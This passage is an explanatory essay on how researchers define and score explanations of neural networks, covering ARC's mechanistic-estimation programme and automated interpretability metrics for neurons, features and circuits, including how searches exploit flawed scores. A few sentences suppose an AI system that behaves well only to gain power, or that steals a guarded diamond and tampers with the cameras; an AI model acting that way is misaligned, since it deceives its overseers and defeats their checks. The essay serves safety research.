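This means that adding a multiple of $X$ to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator $f = 3c_2$ is right on average, but its error is $2c_1$, which is predictable from $c_1$. The expression above equals 2 when $X = c_1$.

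They tested the condition on two problems, one of which was estimating the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

The other problem was the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. If every entry is positive, the permanent is positive too. Christiano and colleagues used linear regression to build an estimator that was accurate with respect to three predictors, but it sometimes returned a negative number for a matrix of positive entries. A more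 natural estimator based on the same predictors avoided this error but did not meet the accuracy condition.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. The condition had looked reasonable until they worked out which estimators it selected. They could tell something was wrong because the correct sign of the answer was already known. In a search for explanations of a neural network, an equally flawed condition might not produce such an obviously wrong result.

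According to Matolcsi, ARC then gave lower priority to the general project of formalising heuristic arguments and concentrated on the parts of its plan that directly concern neural networks.

### At least as good as sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* replaces the list of properties with a benchmark. Researchers ordinarily estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. An estimator based on an understanding of the network should match the accuracy of this method with no more computation.

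Estimating a probability from an explanation of the model should sometimes take far fewer runs than sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

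Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that turns a string of bits $x$ into a number. Running it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. In ARC's first version of the principle, every type of network has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator must meet three conditions:

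- It takes at most about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- Its error satisfies $\big(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
- It is mechanistic.

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has about as much time as it would take to run the network 10,000 times. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

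This version is flawed because the explanation can contain the answer. If $\pi$ is the network's average output written out in digits, the estimator can meet the error limit by copying it, even though $\pi$ does not explain how the network works.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions and fix the explanation before anyone knows which one will come up. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the remaining input $x$, and the estimator has to find the average output for a randomly chosen context. The condition on the error becomes

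$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

A 40-bit context allows about a trillion different questions. If the network has a million weights, an explanation of similar length can't list a trillion answers, so it has to contain something the estimator can use to work them out.

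The condition requires accuracy only on average over contexts, not in each one. A context might encode an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and an explanation fixed in advance can't contain information about that program. Requiring accuracy in every context would mean the estimator had to predict what any program does without help from the explanation.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends arbitrarily on ten of its input bits and ignores the rest. An explanation can show that the other bits don't matter, but the estimator still has 1,024 combinations of those ten bits to check. If it has time for only half of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

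The principle doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. This differs from the checker that Christiano described in 2022. ARC gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps a very unusual one. An explanation can include the fact that this happened, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC could require a proof if it also multiplied the estimator's allowed time by the length of the weights, but it doubts that this much computation would be practical. ARC is willing to judge an explanation by the estimates it leads to. A separate version of the principle also requires that a computer can find the explanation.

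### What "mechanistic" rules out

If the estimator did not have to be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because sampling takes the permitted time, has the permitted error on average, and needs no explanation. The principle's connection with explanation therefore depends entirely on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure. ARC illustrates this with a network that takes $n$ bits, and an explanation that suggests an average output of 0 and says nothing else of use. The estimator tries a hundred inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling would now return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

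$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it knows about the hundred inputs it has checked, and nothing in the explanation connects them with the rest. With $n = 20$, that is about 0.0001.

If the network does output 1 on every input, the sampling estimate is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this because it believes that a network with such regular behaviour must have a short explanation for it, and that the estimator should not return 1 without that explanation. This requirement makes more sense for a network that behaves well whenever anyone tests it, since a hundred good results may be little evidence of what it will do in other circumstances.

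The working rule, according to ARC researcher Michael Winer, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. This applies to parts of the network as well as the whole. If two neurons fire together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on the assumption that they generally do. The rule also forbids constructing some complicated object from the network and sampling that instead.

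ARC suggests a ban on random sampling as a more convenient rule, but only as a rough guide that isn't entirely correct. Winer's counterexample compares how many numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors with how many have an odd number. Each even case scores $+1$ and each odd case $-1$, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and their scores add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the unchecked scores have the same average as the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of $40/1000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator can use the same 1,000 random numbers and differ only in assuming that the unchecked scores average 0, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

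Winer also associates the word with breaking a network into pieces that can't combine to deceive anyone. No single neuron can deceive, but many neurons together might, so the pieces must be independent of one another as well as simple. He suspects that this property is much weaker than his main rule, and he warns readers that they won't get a complete sense of the concept.

ARC argues that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. Those opinions may be enough for a small group designing algorithms by hand, but a program that searches for explanations can't consult them. Suppose the program trained a second network to predict the average output from the context, and submitted that network as the explanation. The network might well meet the limits on time and error at a given level of precision. A researcher at ARC would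 reject it as a summary of past observations, but the program would need a formal rule to do the same.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has tried its standard on some very small networks, which it published as *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

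ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance. It grades the estimate by comparing its error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC also uses surprise accounting as a stricter test of whether it fully understands the network.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a network ARC built by hand | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
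|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gives each position a score and chooses the higher score. ARC showed that the possible pairs of numbers, drawn as points on a plane, fall into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is

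$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger to see that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network makes mistakes only when the inputs are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about

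$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

very close to the rate that ARC measured. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be this precise, and the calculation took a handful of operations.

The total surprise is about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the first four wedges, and about 22 from the near-equalities in the last two wedges. ARC thinks it plausible that training put in a similar amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

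Going through the wedges one by one won't work for larger networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but it is less sure.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. One stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Three others compare the most recent number with the largest so far, and two of these leave out one particular earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because if the maximum falls, that number must have been the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, although it needs 22 hidden neurons.

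By ARC's standard, this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, though many interpretability researchers would be pleased with it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how much the approximations matter. Knowing one good way to do the task doesn't explain why the trained network gets 95.3% of cases right instead of 99%.

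This favours the standard because it shows clearly where the understanding ends, but it is discouraging for a method meant to work on language models with billions of parameters. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough, and has posed this as a public challenge. A single estimate could be right by luck, so a method has to match sampling on average over many networks. To check this, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights, which takes little compute, or training networks from different random seeds, which is a better test but takes more.

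### Random networks and the public contest

ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. The task is to use the weights of a multilayer perceptron to estimate its average output on random inputs. ARC's method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using cumulants, which are summary statistics that include the mean, the variance and measures of how two or more activations vary together.

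*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a reason this should work. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem the sum has a nearly normal distribution, which a few low-order cumulants describe well. With more computation, the method can include more cumulants. In a simplified account by ARC, it includes cumulants up to order $d$, the largest whole number with $n^d < 1/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width of the network and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of runs there is time for. With a width of 256 and time for 100,000 runs, the method can include the roughly 65,000 pairs of neurons. Including triples would require time for about 17 million runs.

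The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the average over random weights as the network's width grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular one. Winer reports that the method is more efficient than sampling on this average. ARC has also matched sampling on some other random problems, including the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$.

All these problems are limited as tests of a definition of explanation because they leave nothing to explain. Random weights have no structure from training, so the explanation $\pi$ is empty and the estimate comes entirely from the estimator. Trained networks are harder. ARC has studied networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. It doesn't expect the same method to work there, because training may make the high-order cumulants the important ones. ARC found a way to put the necessary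 information into the explanation, but when it described the work, it had only partly solved how to turn that information into an estimate efficiently.

According to Winer, as of 2026 ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding the structure in a network and giving it to an estimator. ARC's best guess was that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the weights. Winer considers continued failure to find good examples a "huge red flag".

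ARC has also opened the random-network problem to the public through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it set up with the competition platform AIcrowd. The challenge offers at least $100,000 in prizes for finding better algorithms than ARC's own. The blogger jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, describes the task as estimating the average of each of 256 outputs of a 32-layer network, with too little computation to do so by sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* warns that the organisers will score entries again if they make major changes to how they count computation. Even defining how much computation an estimate uses takes some work. A winning entry would improve the estimator, but because the networks have random weights, it could not show what an explanation of a trained network should contain.

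### Which facts need explaining

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, when ARC still planned to search for explanations using a score and a fixed amount of computation. He doubted that anyone could design a score that would direct the search to the right facts.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most intuitive standards, the better explanation of the model's behaviour would derive both facts from gravity, but a score that rewarded this would push the search towards rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. The search could then need far more compute than training the model did, and use up its compute before it found anything relevant to safety. The opposite problem arises when a model behaves well only as a strategy for gaining power, because the score must then reward deeper explanations.

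One obvious way to define a good explanation is that it explains only as much as the model itself knows. Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. It's hard to say what a network that finds the second-largest number "knows", and ARC's work on such networks does not suggest a definition.

He raised a related problem about goals. People often explain events by saying that someone competent wanted them to happen. For example, we expect food in a shop because the staff are supposed to put it there, and we don't need to know how they do it. An explanation of a complicated system will probably need some steps like this. But suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and the whole explanation of why the cameras show the diamond is that the system is competent and wants them to. That explanation would also hold if the system had stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

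ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer expects to have to divide the effort this way. It now imagines a single explanation, about as large as the network, that a search builds during training and that helps answer typical questions about the network. The explanation can leave out the endless unimportant details, because the estimator deals with them when it answers a question. The estimator can take more of them into account if it has more time. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question.

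For example, ARC used to think that an explanation of a chess model could accept the value of a queen as a brute fact. It now wants to deduce how much less likely the model is to win after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing out a number of games. ARC acknowledged that the changes to its plan make it look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to the earlier steps.

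The reply answers the objection about gravity, because the search no longer has to choose which facts deserve an explanation. But it assumes that a network's structure fits into an explanation of roughly the network's own size, and that an estimator can use that explanation. ARC has not yet shown this for the 432-parameter network.

ARC also still has to choose which facts about the outside world to take as given. If a model uses a calculator, the explanation needs to include the fact that calculators give correct answers. ARC plans to learn such facts from data, and hopes to learn roughly the ones that the model learned. Winer adds that nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC has to estimate that from samples. He thinks this is safe because the world, unlike the model, can't have been trained to fool people.

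That distinction is becoming less clear. People paste the output of one model into another, models read web pages that other models wrote, and AI agents exchange messages. So some of a model's input comes from systems themselves trained to look good. Sampling can still show how common such inputs are, but Winer's reason for trusting the source of a model's inputs doesn't apply to them.

Matolcsi wrote that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success, and says that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

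## Approximate scores that are repaired when they fail

ARC has worked on a definition for years and does not yet have an adequate estimate for a network with 432 parameters. Other researchers started searching for explanations without a definition. They rank them with an approximate score and change the score when a bad explanation does well on it.

The best argument for using approximate scores and repairing them when they fail is that nobody can list in advance everything they want from an explanation. When a bad explanation scores highly, researchers discover a requirement they forgot to state. ARC learned this way when the accuracy condition favoured the worse estimator. Researchers who wait for a complete definition miss what they could find with a rough score in the meantime, as well as the failures that could help them work out what the definition should contain.

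The argument only works if somebody notices the failures. So far, somebody usually has, by running a stricter test than the score itself.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from its description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model given only this description then predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each word of some test passages. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

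This let researchers rank descriptions across a whole model without a human judge. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The researchers could also raise the scores, for example by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

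They had a more demanding score in mind, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the network runs, and measures how far the network's output moves. If $D$ is the average size of that movement, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{neuron set to its predicted activations})}{D(\text{neuron set to its average activation})}.$$

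A description scores 1 if it is perfect and leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it is no more useful than the neuron's average. This score took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also worried that a description might predict well by using a code that people couldn't read, so they checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

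Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

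The neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the words on which the neuron fired. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained information about the neurons, but they were wrong much more often than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues computed the score on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is

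$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%,$$

so the bad description would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200.

Among the 300 descriptions, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This may understate how closely the two measures are related, because all 300 descriptions scored at least 0.8, so their scores varied little.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", the network answers 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect. They then changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons with similar GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing the neurons whose activity best matched the relevant words worked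 much better, so the test could detect an effect when there was one.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those that Bills and colleagues released contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Readers may disagree about whether that covers all Italian food, so the score of a vague description depends partly on which model interprets it.

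### Descriptions as classifiers

These results from 2023 concern single neurons and GPT-4's descriptions of them. Researchers have since largely moved to features from sparse autoencoders and changed the scores. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrated the problem with correlation scores using the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that predicted activity on every "stop" would still get a high correlation.

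*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats a description as a classifier that should separate passages where a feature fires from passages where it doesn't. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a mix of both kinds of passage, then picks out those where the feature should fire. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some words marked and judges whether the feature fires on those words. A description that names the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both tests helps identify what is wrong with it.

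They compared the scores with people's ratings of the same descriptions. Embedding scoring, the cheapest method in the table, uses a small model to measure how similar in meaning the description is to each passage.

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, cheaper version | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
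| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The ratings cover only 81 descriptions, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.59 could be due to chance. The lower cost matters more because it lets researchers score each description on many more examples.

The new scores still depend on which examples the researchers choose. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions, they scored each feature on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it doesn't. A balanced test like this understates the errors of broad descriptions. For the neuron that fires on 50 of 1,000 words, "city names" covers 90% of the firing words and about 2% of the others, so it would score about 94% on a balanced test. "Proper nouns" covers all the firing words and about 16% of the others, so it would score about 92%. The scores are close even though "city names" makes 25 errors on the full list and "proper nouns" makes 150.

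The distortion is larger for features, which Paulo and colleagues say fire in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description covers every context in which such a feature fires and 1% of the rest. It would score 99.5% on a balanced test, even though the feature doesn't fire in about 99% of the contexts the description covers. A better test would include passages that nearly fit, such as "stop" without "don't". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of non-firing examples needs more work. They also note that their scores don't take the length of a description into account, so the list of 50 words would score very well.

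Tests that rely on people had a similar weakness. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues observe that most such studies check a description only against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures recall alone. They designed a cheaper way for crowd workers to estimate the correlation between a concept and the neuron's activity over its whole range.

Paulo and colleagues also responded to Huang's finding about interventions. They found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, though no simple description fits its inputs. To score a description of a feature's effects, they change the feature while the model generates text, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the description given the altered text than given ordinary text.

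They anticipated a loophole in this score. A strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. They therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's predictions. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so discarding them would lose some features whose effects are easy to explain.

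### Dictionaries as compression

All these scores take the list of features as given. The sparse autoencoder that produces the list needs its own score, and the usual one depends on the arbitrary penalty $\lambda$. Description length replaces the penalty with a count of the bits needed to send the model's activations to someone who has the autoencoder's dictionary. A better dictionary makes this message shorter. For each activation, the message contains the dictionary entries in use, their strengths, and a correction for any remaining error.

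Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 entries and each activation uses 32 of them. Naming the 32 entries takes

$$\log_2\binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits.}$$

If each strength takes 8 bits, the message is 586 bits long before any corrections. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each entry in use, or 32 bits in all. This is worthwhile only if the larger dictionary leaves less error or uses fewer entries. If the error stays the same, the message gets shorter only with 30 or fewer entries in use.

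This isn't enough to rule out Sharkey and colleagues' extreme case, in which every datapoint gets its own entry. With a million activations and a million entries, naming the right entry takes only 20 bits, and there is no error to correct. The score must therefore also count the bits needed to send the dictionary. If each entry is a list of 3,584 numbers at 8 bits each, it takes 28,672 bits, and a dictionary with one entry per activation saves nothing over sending the activations directly. The dictionary with 16,384 entries, shared among a million activations, adds about 470 bits to each message.

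The count now depends on how much data there is to send. Over 100 million activations, the same dictionary adds about 5 bits to each. Doubling its size then adds about 37 bits per activation in total, compared with about 500 when there are a million. A larger dictionary could therefore score worse than a smaller one with a million activations and better with 100 million, although the model is the same. Description length gives $\lambda$ a meaning, but researchers still have to decide how much data to count and how precisely to record each number.

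### Random networks with good scores

A score for features should be lower when a network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, it compared the trained model with several versions with random weights. Some had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. One version kept the trained weights only in the layers that convert words to activations and back.

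They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of every version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and computed fuzzing scores. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. As a control, they replaced each word's input to the trained model with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

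The control suggests that random weights scramble a word's representation in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that fires on one particular word. The description "fires on the word 'table'" is then accurate and easy to test. Heap and colleagues accept that one could call this a faithful account of the little that a random network does. The score worked as its designers intended, but they had not designed it to test whether features reflect what the network learned in training.

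Description length would probably not distinguish trained from random networks either. In the main experiments, the autoencoders always used 32 entries at a time, so naming the entries took the same number of bits for both kinds of network. The message could be shorter for a trained network only if its autoencoder left less error, and in many settings the errors were similar.

Heap and colleagues recommend running every score on a random network as well and reporting both results. They also measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in the random models it stayed low. This measure would fail as a score to maximise, because it was consistently high for the control, where the features responded to noise. A search would have to combine it with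 a test of whether the description works, and someone would have to decide how to weigh the two.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But their result means that a high average score is weak evidence of learned features until someone has computed the score for a random network.

### Where experts and scores disagree

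*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked how well the repaired scores agree with experts. Three language models each described 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model, and every description received a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each sorting features into five categories. The two largest were "well explained" and "noisy", the latter for features that fired on passages with nothing in common. Each expert assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest.

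For comparison, Kim and colleagues wrote a rule that sorted the features by score alone. They tested it on the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. One of the researchers had relabelled these features with help from a language model. Under the rule, 58% of the noisy features were classed as well explained and only 10% as noisy. In the experts' sessions, 67% to 87% were classed as noisy. Averaged over the five categories, F1 was 0.36 for the rule, 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert with a classifier, and 0.62 for the three experts combined.

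Between them, the experts had judged all 233 features by hand, so the 0.62 reflects human judgment without any automation. The low figures for single experts come mostly from the classifiers, since each expert's own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The reference labels are one researcher's opinion, and the experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy". The system also chose many ambiguous features for the experts to inspect, so the 58% may not hold for features in general. Even so, that result shows that averaging several scores does not remove a mistake they share. A language model can describe a theme that isn't there, and a language model that reads the description may then find enough of the theme for the description to pass the test.

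The experts also found a fault that no score for a single feature can detect. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each description was accurate, so only someone who compared the two features could see the problem. Compression may even encourage this fault, because leaving "state" out of the general feature saves one entry in the message, about 17 bits in the earlier example, every time the word appears.

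Kim and colleagues propose relying on agreement between several describers and several scores, with people checking the doubtful cases. But agreement can mislead people. One expert, who read the phrases the describers agreed on before reading the passages themselves, reversed three judgements after a closer look.

### Circuits that survive intervention

Researchers test a circuit by removing the rest of the network. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Let $m$ be how strongly the network favours "Mary" over "John". The experimenter replaces the activations outside the circuit and computes

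$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{network with only the circuit intact})}{m(\text{full network})} \times 100\%.$$

The whole network always gets 100%, so a search also has to prefer small circuits. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, does this by pruning. It uses a second prompt with the same form but different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal on each connection in turn with the signal from the second prompt. If this changes the network's output by less than a threshold, the connection stays cut. Otherwise ACDC restores it. The remaining connections are the circuit.

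The threshold serves the same purpose as $\lambda$, but it limits only the damage from each cut, not the total. With a threshold of 0.01, cutting 500 connections could move the output by almost 5. The resulting circuit can also depend on the order of the cuts. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC can cut whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so different orders may produce different circuits that do equally well.

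ACDC selects connections but does not identify what information they carry. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests claims about that information. In the A B C A B example, one component is supposed to store, at the position of C, the fact that the previous word was B. If it does, we should be able to replace its output there with its output from any other text in which the previous word was B, without hurting the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

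This test catches explanations that name the right components but misdescribe what they do. But an explanation that permits no replacements gets a perfect score, just as the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit, so researchers again have to reward simplicity. The test also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path through the network separately. A small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A signal can pass through one of the heads in a layer or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, without counting the network's other components.

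*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much a circuit's score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. It identifies six choices, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

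An example shows how much one choice can matter. Suppose the full network favours the right name by 3 units. The circuit contributes 2 of these, and a component outside it adds the other 1 on every sentence of this type, whatever the names are.

| What replaces the outside component's activation | Preference left | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Its average over sentences of this type | 3 | 100% |
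| Zero | 2 | 67% |

Both results are correct. Replacing an activation with its average removes only what varies between sentences, so the experiment tests how the network picks one name over another. Replacing it with zero also removes what all the sentences share, so the circuit has to perform more of the computation.

Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits and found that the scores were very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method. The circuit for the John and Mary sentences was described by its discoverers as a set of connections, but they tested it by replacing whole components. That test leaves intact every connection between the components they kept, including connections outside the circuit.

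Miller and colleagues ask researchers to be precise about what they claim for a circuit, rather than proposing one correct score, and they released software that runs many versions of the test quickly. This is a good repair for a person studying one circuit, but an automated search still needs a single objective. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of intervention partly defines which circuit is best, so before the search starts, someone has to decide what the circuit must explain and what can be taken as given.

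### What a search does to the errors

An imperfect score causes more trouble in a search than when it grades a few explanations, because the search selects for whatever makes the score high, including its errors. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best score among 1,000 candidates is about

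$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6.$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's quality is about 2.3, which is below the best candidate's quality of about 3.2 but far above 0, the average for a candidate picked at random. With errors like these, a longer search keeps finding better explanations.

Now suppose one candidate in 10,000 is like the list of 50 words. Its quality is 0, but a loophole gives it a score of 10.

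| Candidates | Best score without loopholes | Winner's quality without loopholes | Chance that the search includes a loophole | Winner's average quality with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 9.5% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The loophole hardly matters when the search covers up to about 1,000 candidates. Beyond that, more searching makes the result worse, and with 100,000 candidates the search almost always returns a worthless explanation with an excellent score. Someone who tested the score on 100 explanations would probably have missed the problem.

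Testing on new passages exposes descriptions that scored well only because the original passages happened to suit them. If the score itself is flawed, as with the features of random networks, a description will score just as well on the new passages.

An approximate score is therefore fairly safe for choosing among a few descriptions of each feature. If researchers generate ten descriptions for each of a million features and keep the best, loopholes at the rate in the table would spoil the descriptions of about 1,000 features. That is tolerable for a searchable catalogue, but perhaps not for an audit looking for one dangerous feature.

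Bills and colleagues have already used stronger optimisation, as Atkinson and Feucht report. They searched for directions in activation space that would be easy to explain, alternating between describing a direction and adjusting it by gradient descent so that its activity matched the activity predicted from the description. In the layer they examined, the average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search may have found real features that the neurons mix together, but it may also have found directions that are easy to describe and that the network never uses. The score can't distinguish these cases, because the search raised it by changing the direction being explained. Only an intervention would show whether the network uses the direction.

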